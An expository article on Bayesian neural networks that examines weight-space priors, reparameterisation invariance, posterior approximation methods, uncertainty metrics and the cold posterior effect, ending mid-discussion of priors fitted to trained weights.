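# Weight-space priors and reparameterisation invariance as causes of poor posterior approximation in Bayesian neural networks

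## Bayesian neural networks and the two suspected causes

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single fixed values. An ordinary network is a function f(x; w) that uses a long list of adjustable numbers w, the weights, to turn an input x, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. Training looks for one good setting of w, but many different settings fit the same training data, and they can disagree about inputs unlike any in the data. A BNN averages the predictions of all plausible settings and counts more heavily those that account better for the data. The averaged prediction is less confident where the settings disagree.

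David MacKay and Radford Neal developed Bayesian neural networks in the 1990s. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls them the most principled framework for measuring a network's uncertainty, but reports that they have consistently done worse in benchmarks than deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several ordinary networks. Combining the two methods does not reliably help. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that large ensembles of Bayesian networks predict worse than large ensembles of ordinary ones. It closes with a list of possible explanations, including poorly specified priors on the weights and a lack of reparameterisation invariance.

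### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior p(w) is the probability distribution that the modeller places on the weights before seeing any data. The usual choice is the isotropic Gaussian prior, in which every weight independently follows a normal distribution with mean zero and one shared variance τ². Its density is proportional to exp(−‖w‖² / 2τ²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so large weights count as improbable. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the answers in the data set D. For n pairs of inputs and answers it is a product:

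p(D | w) = p(y₁ | f(x₁; w)) × … × p(yₙ | f(xₙ; w))

In classification each factor is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In regression it is usually the height of a normal curve around the network's output. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

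The prediction for a new input x′ is then the posterior predictive, an average over all weight settings:

p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | f(x′; w)) p(w | D) dw

Suppose only three weight settings were plausible, all equally so, and they gave probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.25 that a picture shows a cat. The posterior predictive probability would be their average, 0.60. Ordinary training might have ended at the first setting and given a probability of 0.95.

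The MAP estimate (maximum a posteriori) is the single weight setting with the highest posterior density. Taking logarithms, and using the isotropic Gaussian prior, it is the w that minimises

−log p(D | w) + ‖w‖² / 2τ²

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, with strength 1/(2τ²), so halving the prior variance doubles the penalty. Training with weight decay therefore looks for a MAP estimate, even when it isn't intended to be Bayesian. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas et al., 2023) does not count such a point solution as Bayesian on its own, because it does not average over the posterior.

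Nobody can compute the posterior of a modern network exactly, because the integral for p(D) runs over every weight. Trying ten values per weight would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations for a network with a hundred weights, and modern networks have millions or billions. The integral has an exact solution for some models, such as linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, but not for neural networks, because their weights pass through nonlinear functions inside the likelihood. The integral for the posterior predictive has the same problem. The posterior also has many peaks (modes), so a method that explores only one may miss most of the probability.

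### Ways of approximating the posterior

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior of a trained network with a Gaussian centred at the MAP estimate. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior there, so sharply curved directions get a small variance and flat ones a large variance. With a single weight, a curvature of 4 gives a variance of 1/4. With d weights, the curvature is a d × d matrix, the Hessian. A million weights would give it a trillion entries, so practitioners simplify the matrix or, as Jordahn and colleagues did, apply the method only to the last layer.

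Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions q(w), chosen by the user, for the member closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions. The search maximises the average log likelihood under q minus the KL divergence of q from the prior. The first term favours fitting the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. In mean-field variational inference, each weight has its own mean and variance and is independent of the others. This doubles the number of parameters to train, and q cannot express that one weight may grow provided that another shrinks.

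SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to snapshots of the weights taken late in training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the weights after each small batch of data. If it continues with a constant step size after the network has settled, the weights keep moving around a good region. The mean of the snapshots gives the Gaussian's centre, and their spread gives its covariance. Jordahn and colleagues took 100 snapshots for most of their networks.

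Markov chain sampling does not assume that the posterior is Gaussian. A chain moves through weight space in random steps, under rules that ensure it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability in the limit of an infinitely long run. These rules use only ratios of posterior densities or gradients of the log posterior density, and the unknown p(D) drops out of both. The chain can in principle move between modes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method, needs gradients over the full data set, which makes it impractical for most uses.

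A deep ensemble consists of K networks trained from different random starts, whose predicted probabilities the user averages. Its inventors proposed it in 2017 as a non-Bayesian method. Others have since read it as a crude posterior approximation, made of K spikes at K MAP estimates. In an ensemble of Bayesian networks, a Gaussian or some other local distribution qₖ replaces each spike:

q(w) = (q₁(w) + … + qₖ(w)) / K

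The Laplace approximation, SWAG and mean-field inference usually approximate the posterior around a single mode. A deep ensemble reaches several modes but represents each by a single point. An ensemble of these local approximations should capture both several modes and the spread around each, so its poor performance is puzzling.

### Kinds of uncertainty and how to score them

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when two experts would label the same blurred image differently, and more examples of the same kind do not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine which function is right. The averaged prediction is not enough to distinguish them. It is 0.5 if every plausible network gives a picture a probability of 0.5, and also if half of them give 0.99 and the other half 0.01.

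Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, separates the two cases. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 in both, but the individual networks have an average entropy of 0.69 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. The measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies, which is zero in the first case and 0.64 in the second. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split is a modelling convention, because the same variability may fall on either side depending on the modeller's choice of model class and features.

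The main score for predictions is the log predictive density, the average log probability that the model gives to the correct answers on held-out data. Higher is better, and the negative of this score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). A correct answer given probability 0.9 contributes −0.105 to the sum being averaged, and one given probability 0.01 contributes −4.6, so one confident mistake lowers the sum as much as about 44 correct answers at 0.9. The measure is trustworthy because, in expectation, the NLL is at its minimum only when the model's probabilities are the true ones, a standard result cited in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017).

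Expected calibration error (ECE) covers a narrower property. Guo and colleagues illustrate calibration with 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. To compute the ECE, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − confidence|

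*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, explains that the ECE weights each bin by its share of the predictions because the bins hold different numbers of them. If 600 of 1,000 predictions have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 400 have confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.72, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038.

A useless model can have a low ECE. Arbel and colleagues describe a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequency of each class, which gives an ECE of zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that sparsely filled bins make the estimate noisy, that the usual version covers only the top-ranked class, and that ECE is a highly discontinuous function of the model's confidence. When ECE and log predictive density disagree, log predictive density is more trustworthy.

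A third test uses out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. Jordahn and colleagues, for instance, showed images of house numbers to networks trained on the ten everyday object classes of CIFAR-10. The networks cannot classify these images correctly, but their uncertainty should rise. Performance is measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) interprets as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here an unfamiliar input, gets a higher score than a negative one. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. If three familiar images have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.4 and 0.7, the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.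 Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a model that is far too uncertain about everything can still do well on it, while its log predictive density suffers.

### The two suspected causes

The first suspected cause is the prior. No one has beliefs about the value of an individual weight among millions, and modellers choose the isotropic Gaussian largely for convenience. But the network turns any distribution over weights into a distribution over functions, which may be one that nobody would have chosen because it favours functions that are too simple, too erratic, or confident about every input before training. If so, even the exact posterior can predict badly, and approximating it more accurately does not fix the problem.

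The second suspicion concerns redundancy among the weights. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, illustrate it with a network of two weights:

f(x; w) = w₁ ReLU(w₂x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In the network w₂ ReLU(w₁x), the setting w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 gives 2x for positive x and zero otherwise. So does w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 4, and any other setting reached by multiplying w₂ by a positive number and dividing w₁ by the same number. A change of weights that leaves the function the same, as this one does, is called a reparameterisation. No data could distinguish the two settings, since they have the same likelihood. But the curvature differs between them, so a Laplace approximation has a different covariance at each, and the user gets two different amounts of uncertainty about one function.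 The settings that compute this function also lie along the curve w₁w₂ = 2, which a Gaussian cannot follow, so it puts some probability on weights that compute a different function and may not fit the data.

With the usual Gaussian prior, the true posterior can assign different densities to weights that compute the same function, so Roy and colleagues are not quite right that it should assign them one density. The squared weights sum to 5 in the first setting and 16.25 in the second, so for τ = 1 the prior density is about 277 times higher at the first, and the exact posterior density differs by the same factor. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, point out that a prior that gave equal density to weights related by this kind of rescaling would have to be improper, meaning that its total probability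 is infinite. Other redundancies remain under the Gaussian prior. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes neither the function nor the density. The two suspected causes therefore overlap, and a difference in density between equivalent weights does not always come from the approximation.

### Where error can enter

A BNN can predict poorly because of its prior, its likelihood or its approximation to the posterior. Model error means that the prior or the likelihood is wrong for the problem, and it would remain even if we computed the posterior exactly. The likelihood can be wrong as easily as the prior. Arbel and colleagues describe work arguing that the common image benchmarks, which are carefully curated, have much cleaner labels than the standard likelihood allows for. Approximation error is the gap between the exact posterior of the chosen model and the distribution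 q used in its place. Unintended priors on functions belong to model error, and the mishandling of redundant weights belongs mainly to approximation error.

Combination error arises when the members of an ensemble are each acceptable alone but combine poorly. Jordahn and colleagues tuned the settings of each Bayesian member separately, so that each gave good probabilities by itself. Where members disagree, averaging their predictions lowers confidence but tends to raise accuracy, so well-calibrated members can form an underconfident ensemble. This effect does not depend on either suspected cause, priors or redundant weights.

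An experiment can separate error due to the prior from error due to the approximation by holding one fixed and varying the other. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, ran several approximation methods under four families of prior to study the cold posterior effect, the finding that artificially sharpening the posterior improves predictions. They expected the effect to change with the prior across methods if the prior caused it, and with the method if the approximation did. In their results the method mattered more, though all four priors were simple distributions over individual weights.

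The two causes are hard to separate in practice. For their Laplace approximations, Jordahn and colleagues chose the prior variance that gave the best log predictive density on validation data. A variance chosen this way can compensate for defects of the Gaussian approximation as well as express a belief about the weights, and it is impossible to tell from a good score which it has done.

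## What a prior on weights implies about functions

A random draw of every weight from the prior defines one function, given by the network's output at every input with those weights held fixed. Many such draws give a sample from the induced function prior and show which functions the weight prior favours. The result can be surprising even for a tiny network.

If both weights in w₁ ReLU(w₂x) are drawn from a standard normal distribution, w₂ is negative in half of all draws, and the function is then exactly zero for every positive x. In the other half, the function is a straight line for positive x, with slope w₁w₂. This slope is larger than 3 in size about 2% of the time, roughly seven times as often as a single standard normal draw (0.27%). A modeller who only meant that each weight is probably between −2 and 2 has also made these assumptions about the function.

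### How the variance grows with depth

In a deeper network the scale of the output changes from layer to layer, and a short calculation gives the rate. Let every hidden layer have m units, and ignore bias terms, the constants that units usually add to their sums. Unit k in layer l computes

hₖ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σⱼ Wⱼₖ ReLU(hⱼ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where the sum runs over the m units below, and the weights Wⱼₖ are independent with mean zero and variance σ². Squaring the sum and averaging over the weights removes all the cross terms, which leaves m σ² times the average of ReLU(h)² in the layer below. Since h is as likely to be positive as negative, ReLU removes half of its average square. The variance therefore follows the rule

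variance in layer l = (m σ² / 2) × variance in layer l − 1

With N(0, 1) weights and a width of 512, each hidden layer multiplies the variance by 256. Five hidden layers multiply it by 256⁵, or about 10¹², so the outputs have a standard deviation of about a million. A classifier converts its outputs to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes one class 22,000 times as probable as another if its output is 10 higher. Nearly every network drawn from this prior therefore assigns almost all the probability to one class before any data is observed.

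With a weight variance of 2/m the factor is 1, so the variance stays constant at any depth. Practitioners call this He initialisation and use it to set the starting weights for ordinary training. A weight variance of 1/m halves the variance at each layer. The table compares the three choices for an input of length 1, five hidden layers and first-layer weights of variance 1. The last column gives the largest of ten class probabilities in a typical draw.

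| Weight variance | Output variance, width 64 | Output variance, width 512 | Typical top probability, width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.00 |
| 2/width | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1/width | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Papers use similar terms for independent, zero-mean Gaussian priors with different variances. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) gave every weight an N(0, 1) prior and cited five earlier papers that had done so. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) describes the usual choice as a Gaussian whose standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also divides the variance by the width, and treats the remaining constants as part of the hypothesis that the modeller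 is testing. A claim that "the standard Gaussian prior" works well or badly is therefore incomplete without the width, depth and scaling rule.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, proved that in a ReLU network without biases, changing the prior variance of any layer only multiplies the output by a constant. The priors in the three rows of the table therefore produce functions with the same shapes at different heights, and in a classifier the height determines the confidence. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, use this to set the prior by choosing the output variance first and deriving the weight variance from it. For an output variance of 4 in the network above, each later layer needs a weight variance of about 2.64/512.

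Wilson and Izmailov show that if all weights and biases share one standard deviation γ, shrinking γ makes the biases in later layers count for more relative to the weights. At γ = 0.05, a bias in the third layer counts 400 times as much as it would at γ = 1, and the network's output hardly depends on its input. Wenzel and colleagues drew a small network from its prior to generate artificial data. A standard deviation of 1 put nearly all the labels in one class, and 0.05 gave more varied labels that barely depended on the inputs, so they used He scaling for the weights and 0.05 for the biases.

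### The wide-network limit

Neal showed in the 1990s what happens when a network with one hidden layer becomes very wide. The output is a sum of m independent terms, one per hidden unit. If the variance of the output weights shrinks as 1/m, the central limit theorem makes the sum normally distributed as m grows. The same argument applies to the outputs at several inputs together, so the function prior becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, then describes the whole prior. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, gives it as

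k(x, x′) = σ₂² E[φ(w·x + b) φ(w·x′ + b)] + σ_b²

Here φ is the nonlinear function in the hidden units, σ₂² is the rescaled variance of the output weights, σ_b² is the variance of the output bias, and E is the average over the prior on one hidden unit's weights w and bias b. In 2018, Lee et al. and Matthews et al. extended the result to deep networks, in which each layer's kernel determines the joint Gaussian distribution used to compute the next layer's average.

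For ReLU units without biases, this recursion has a simple form for the correlation ρ between the outputs at two inputs:

next ρ = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ (π − arccos ρ)] / π

The weight variance cancels out of ρ. For two inputs at right angles, ρ starts at 0 and rises to 0.32, 0.49, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74 over five hidden layers. Depth therefore makes a random network's responses to different inputs more similar, and rescaling the weights cannot undo this. This effect is separate from overconfidence, which depends on the scale of the weights.

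The limit also makes inference easy. For regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior of a Gaussian process has an exact formula. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior of the network converges to this Gaussian process posterior. But the kernel is fixed before any data arrive. In the exact formula, the uncertainty at a new input depends on the training inputs but not on their targets. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel also cannot learn from labels that two kinds of image belong together. Wilson and Izmailov, by contrast, compare training a finite network to learning a kernel. Noci and colleagues add that infinitely wide networks perform worse in practice than finite ones.

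*Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) gives a proof that if the variances of the last layer and of the noise are random with an inverse-gamma distribution, a wide network tends to a Student-t process, which is similar to a Gaussian process but has heavier tails. The familiar Gaussian limit is thus partly a result of fixing those variances in advance.

### Heavier tails in finite networks

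In a finite network with Gaussian weights, the units beyond the first layer are not Gaussian. Given the activations in the layer below, a unit is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by those activations, so it is Gaussian with a variance proportional to the sum of their squares. That sum varies from draw to draw, so the unit's prior is a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same variance. All the units in a layer share this random variance, so they tend to be large together even though they are uncorrelated. When the layer below is very wide, the sum of squares hardly varies relative to its mean, and both effects fade.

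Kurtosis measures the size of the effect. It is the average fourth power of a quantity with mean zero divided by the square of its variance, and it equals 3 for any Gaussian. Suppose the m units below are independent N(0, 1) values. Their squares after ReLU have mean 1/2 and variance 5/4, so the average of the squared sum is m²/4 + 5m/4, which is 1 + 5/m times the square of the mean. Each additional layer multiplies the kurtosis by this factor, which gives the formula of Noci and colleagues for a network with L layers of weights:

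kurtosis = 3 (1 + 5/m)ᴸ⁻¹

With five hidden layers (L = 6), the network's output under the prior has a kurtosis of 3.15 at width 512, close to the Gaussian value of 3, and 22.8 at width 10. At width 100 and L = 50, the kurtosis is about 33. The ratio of depth to width therefore determines how far the prior is from its Gaussian limit.

Noci and colleagues also derived the full density of the output, and report that Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan independently reached similar results in the same year. The density is a mixture with one component for each possible combination of active-unit counts across the layers, plus a spike at exactly zero for draws in which at least one layer has no active units. The spike has probability 1/2 with one hidden unit, as in the two-weight example, and 0.5% with five hidden layers of ten units.

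Vladimirova and colleagues proved in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) that under Gaussian weights a unit in hidden layer l is sub-Weibull with tail parameter l/2. Roughly, the probability of exceeding a large value t falls no more slowly than exp(−c t^(2/l)) for some constant c. In the first layer this is the Gaussian rate exp(−c t²), in the second the exponential rate exp(−c t), and in the fourth only exp(−c √t). *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) found heavy tails under other weight priors too. The 2018 theorem holds at any finite width. It is consistent with a kurtosis of 3.15 at width 512 because it concerns values so extreme that a wide network almost never produces them. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) sampled networks of width 32, 64, 128 and 256 and found that the output tails approached the decay predicted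 by a theory of such rare events as the width grew. Heavy tails are therefore a real property of the function prior, but they are a weak candidate explanation for bad predictions in networks that are much wider than they are deep.

### A prior predictive check

Wenzel and colleagues tested a prior with a prior predictive check, which examines the outputs of networks sampled from the prior. They drew weights from N(0, 1) for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, ran all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images through each sampled network, and averaged the ten class probabilities over the images. For each draw, the average was concentrated on a few classes, which means the network assigned most images to the same few classes. When they averaged over 100 draws, the result was close to uniform. They concluded that N(0, 1) is a poor prior for this network, because no one believes in advance that nearly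 all the images belong to the same few classes.

Overconfidence alone might explain the result, so the check was repeated with He scaling for the weights and N(0, 1) for the biases. Single draws still concentrated on the same classes for all images. The biases were another possible cause, but the concentration remained when their standard deviation was set to one millionth.

The weights leading to each of the ten outputs have the same distribution, so the average over draws must approach uniform for every image as the number of draws grows. This would also happen under a prior with the same symmetry that contained only networks giving every image the same prediction, so the near-uniform average is not evidence for the prior. Individual draws are more informative, and they are troubling because they ignore the differences between images. High confidence in each draw would be less strange,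 since the label of a cat image is nearly certain once the right function is known.

### The reply

Wilson and Izmailov replied that the check mostly reflects the scale of the outputs. Using PreResNet-20, a close relative of ResNet-20, they reproduced the finding that single draws strongly favour one class when the prior variance is 10, but showed that a fairly wide range of smaller variances gives draws that spread their probability over the classes. They noted that one could choose the variance by cross-validation or use the one implied by ordinary weight decay, which in their case gave a standard deviation of 0.24. Even with a variance of 10, networks sampled from the posterior after 10, 100 and 1,000 training images quickly moved to a sensible scale.

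Their larger claim is that the architecture turns a vague prior on weights into a sensible prior on functions. They think the most important property of the prior on functions is which inputs the network treats as similar before training, because this structure continues to affect the posterior even with very large data sets. They sampled 100 sets of weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and measured the correlation across samples between its outputs for pairs of handwritten digits. Pairs of the same digit had consistently higher correlations than pairs of different digits, at prior standard deviations of 0.02, 0.1 and 1.

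In another test they applied 17 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to 100 CIFAR-10 images. For 13 of the 17, the outputs of PreResNet-20 under an N(0, 1) prior were more strongly correlated between the clean and corrupted images than those of a linear model or a standard Gaussian process kernel. The four exceptions mostly altered brightness or colour. They also cite an earlier experiment in which passing CIFAR-10 through an untrained convolutional network raised the test accuracy of a simple kernel classifier from 54% to 71%.

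This evidence shows that random networks have useful structure, but it does not fully resolve the check. The average correlation between the outputs for two clean CIFAR-10 images was about 0.9. The 100 images included ten from each class, so about nine in ten pairs came from different classes. A prior that gives similar outputs for a blurred cat and a clean cat also gives similar outputs for a cat and a lorry, so a single draw will tend to give the cat and the lorry the same label. The average correlation was 0.82 for a linear model, so much of the similarity comes from the images themselves. Putting 0.82 into the recursion for wide ReLU networks gives 0.90 after five hidden layers, although that recursion does not strictly apply to networks with shortcut connections.

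The scale does not fully explain the disagreement either. He scaling gives most of the filters in ResNet-20 a standard deviation between about 0.06 and 0.12, smaller than Wilson and Izmailov's 0.24, yet Wenzel and colleagues saw concentrated draws. The two groups also used different versions of the network and treated the biases differently, and their published tests do not show which difference matters.

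Wilson and Izmailov trained PreResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with growing fractions of random labels and estimated the marginal likelihood p(D), the probability that the model gives to the whole data set before training. This estimate fell as the labels became more random, which suggests that the prior gives more probability to real labels than to noise. But they used a Laplace approximation that kept only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, and such a crude approximation to the posterior gives only weak evidence about the prior.

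### Why one odd draw does not settle the matter

A few data points can remove an absurd function from the posterior. Suppose a function gives the class "cat" a probability of 0.99 for every image and splits the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes. On ten images, one from each class, its likelihood is 0.99 × 0.0011⁹, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁷. A function that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a likelihood of 10⁻¹⁰, about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as high. After these ten images, the posterior would favour the second function even if the prior made the cat function 10¹⁵ times as probable. This is why Wilson and Izmailov saw the posterior recover so quickly, and why an unrealistic sample from the prior doesn't necessarily imply a poor posterior.

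If two functions give the training labels the same probability, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, no matter how many examples there are. This holds even if the functions disagree about every new image. A prior whose individual draws look absurd can therefore be harmless if the data rule out the absurd functions, while one whose draws look reasonable can do harm by giving the wrong relative probabilities to functions that fit equally well. A prior predictive check can miss this problem because it examines typical draws, almost none of which fit the training data.

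A prior on weights has more influence in high dimensions. Fortuin points out that a standard Gaussian is far from uninformative there, because nearly all its probability lies in a thin spherical shell. For a million N(0, 1) weights, the length of the weight vector is almost always within a few units of 1,000. If the weights instead have a standard deviation of 0.06, the length is about 60, and the prior puts practically no probability near that length, although its density is higher there. In directions of weight space that the data do not constrain, the posterior keeps the prior's spread, which affects predictions if those directions matter for new inputs.

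Experiments that compare posteriors are therefore more informative than draws from the prior, but their results so far conflict. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports a strong link between the prior and the cold posterior effect, but also shows that data curation or data augmentation alone can produce the effect. Cheng and colleagues found that replacing the Gaussian with heavier-tailed priors made little difference in the approximate methods they tried, though they warn against concluding that priors are unimportant.

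### What recent work finds in weight priors

If the prior matters mainly by ranking the functions that fit the data, its effect depends on which of these functions random weights produce most often. Recent work suggests that they are the simple ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises experiments by Teney and colleagues (2024), in which most random settings of a network's weights computed functions of a characteristic and often low complexity. It also describes work by Mingard and colleagues (2025), in which the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. This preference for simple functions depends on the settings of the prior. It weakened, and the networks generalised less well, when Mingard and colleagues moved them towards a chaotic regime, in which small changes to the input grow from layer to layer. The scale of the weights can thus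 affect more than confidence, at least outside the bias-free ReLU networks in which it only multiplies the output.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects weight decay to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. It argues that looking for the smallest weights that fit the data already acts as a strong prior towards short programs. This supports the MAP estimate more than the full Bayesian average, because samples from the Gaussian lie in a shell far from the origin, where the result on minimum weights does not apply.

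Some theorists also defend priors on weights as a basis for inference. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and places priors on both the width and the weights. It gives conditions on these priors under which the posterior approaches the true function at nearly the best possible rate as data accumulate, even though the priors do not depend on the amount of data. The weights need not be independent. The result shows that weight priors are not defective in principle, but it covers only exact posteriors of shallow networks, so it leaves open whether the usual Gaussian suits a deep image classifier. Kobialka and colleagues recommend the isotropic Gaussian.

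How well a preference for simple functions works depends on how well it matches the problem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory has proofs linking the simplicity of a class of models to good generalisation, whereas newer accounts rely on the simplicity of individual functions and have no such proof. It also describes an argument that the simplicity preference of ReLU networks is nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for tabular data. If so, the same Gaussian prior on the weights could work well for photographs but poorly for tabular data such as hospital records.

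## Whether better weight priors cure the cold posterior effect

If a prior and a likelihood describe how the data arose, and the posterior is exact, no distorted version of that posterior should predict better on average. Bayesian neural networks often break this rule. Their predictions improve when the user sharpens the posterior by raising it to a power set by a temperature T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

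Raising the posterior density to the power 1/T and renormalising gives a family of distributions indexed by the temperature T. At T = 1 this is the ordinary Bayes posterior. Below 1 it is narrower and is called a cold posterior, and as T approaches 0 all the probability concentrates at the MAP estimate. The cold posterior effect is the finding that some T below 1 gives the best predictions. Wenzel and colleagues describe cooling as overcounting the data. Setting T = 1/10 is equivalent to including every example ten times and multiplying the log density of the prior by ten. At T = 10⁻⁴, 50,000 images count as 500 million.

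Better predictions from a cooled posterior suggest a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the approximation. Researchers who suspected the prior therefore began to use the cold posterior effect to test priors, because a better prior should reduce it.

### Cooling the posterior and tempering the likelihood

A similar recipe applies the power to the likelihood alone:

p_λ(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)^(1/λ) p(w)

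Variational methods temper the posterior, in the terminology of Aitchison's (2020) *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, when the KL term is multiplied by a λ below 1. The published values of λ that Wenzel and colleagues collected ranged from 1/2 down to 10⁻⁵.

A model with one weight shows how cooling differs from tempering. Suppose the prior is N(0, 1) and the data consist of one measurement of the weight, with value 2 and noise variance 1. The posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. Cooling to T = 0.1 keeps the mean at 1 and cuts the variance to 0.05. Tempering with λ = 0.1 also weakens the prior relative to the data, so the mean moves to 1.82 and the variance falls to 0.09.

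With a Gaussian prior, tempering at T with prior variance σ² gives the same posterior as cooling at T with prior variance σ²/T. In the example, cooling at T = 0.1 with a prior variance of 10 again gives a posterior mean of 1.82 and a variance of 0.09. A study that searches over many prior variances therefore covers both tempering and cooling, while one that fixes the variance tests only the method it uses.

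### The original experiments

Wenzel and colleagues put an N(0, 1) prior on every weight of two networks. One was ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and the other combined convolutional and recurrent layers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They drew weights by stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC), which resembles ordinary training with momentum but adds random noise at every step. The size of the noise is proportional to √T, so T = 0 gives ordinary training. They ran the image network for 1,500 passes over the data, shrank the step size to zero in cycles of 50 passes, and kept one network from the end of each cycle, 27 in all.

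At T = 1 the averaged predictions for CIFAR-10 were 88.2% accurate. A single network from ordinary training reached about 92.2%, and the ensemble at T = 10⁻⁴ did better, so cooling gained roughly four points or more. Cooling also improved the log predictive density and the ECE. The film review network was 82% accurate at T = 1 and did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Earlier papers had used cold posteriors without drawing attention to this, in one case because of a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

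They checked the sampler in several ways. The momentum of a correct sampler has a known distribution. For the image network, the momentum of 2 of 132 weight groups fell outside the 99% range of that distribution, about as many as expected by chance. On artificial data generated from the prior, where T = 1 must be best, small networks gave nearly the same results under SG-MCMC as under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and neither method benefited from cooling. Extrapolating to infinitely many samples lowered the NLL at T = 1 only from 0.358 to 0.341, still worse than the colder ensembles. These checks make gross sampling errors unlikely, but a sampler can pass them and still miss parts of the posterior.

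Wenzel and colleagues then examined the prior, because draws from it had looked implausible in the prior predictive check. In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as they added layers or units, which one would expect if a bad prior did more harm in networks with more weights. They also varied the size of the training set. The log prior enters the log posterior once and the log likelihood enters once per example, so the prior has most influence when data are scarce. The results conflicted. With few examples, the Bayesian film review network deteriorated faster than its ordinarily trained counterpart, but the Bayesian image network held up better than its counterpart.

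Changing the scale of the Gaussian prior did not remove the cold posterior effect. Cooling improved ResNet-20 at every prior variance tested, and it still helped under He scaling, which lowered overall performance. If the prior caused the effect, it had to be through its shape.

### Priors modelled on trained weights

Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, looked for a better prior shape by studying the weights of networks trained in the ordinary way. They left out weight decay so that no prior influenced the weights. In a fully connected network for handwritten digits, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. The early layers of ResNet-20 also had heavy tails, while its later layers were close to Gaussian.

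In convolutional layers, which slide small filters (here 3 × 3 grids of weights) across the image, neighbouring weights in a filter tended to have similar values. In ResNet-20 this correlation grew stronger towards the output. The isotropic Gaussian prior treats these weights as independent.

Fortuin and colleagues turned the observations into priors. Two had heavy tails: the Laplace distribution and a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. A weight more than five standard deviations from zero has a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million under a Gaussian, 1 in 1,200 under a Laplace distribution and 1 in 300 under this Student-t. The third was a Gaussian with correlations inside each filter:

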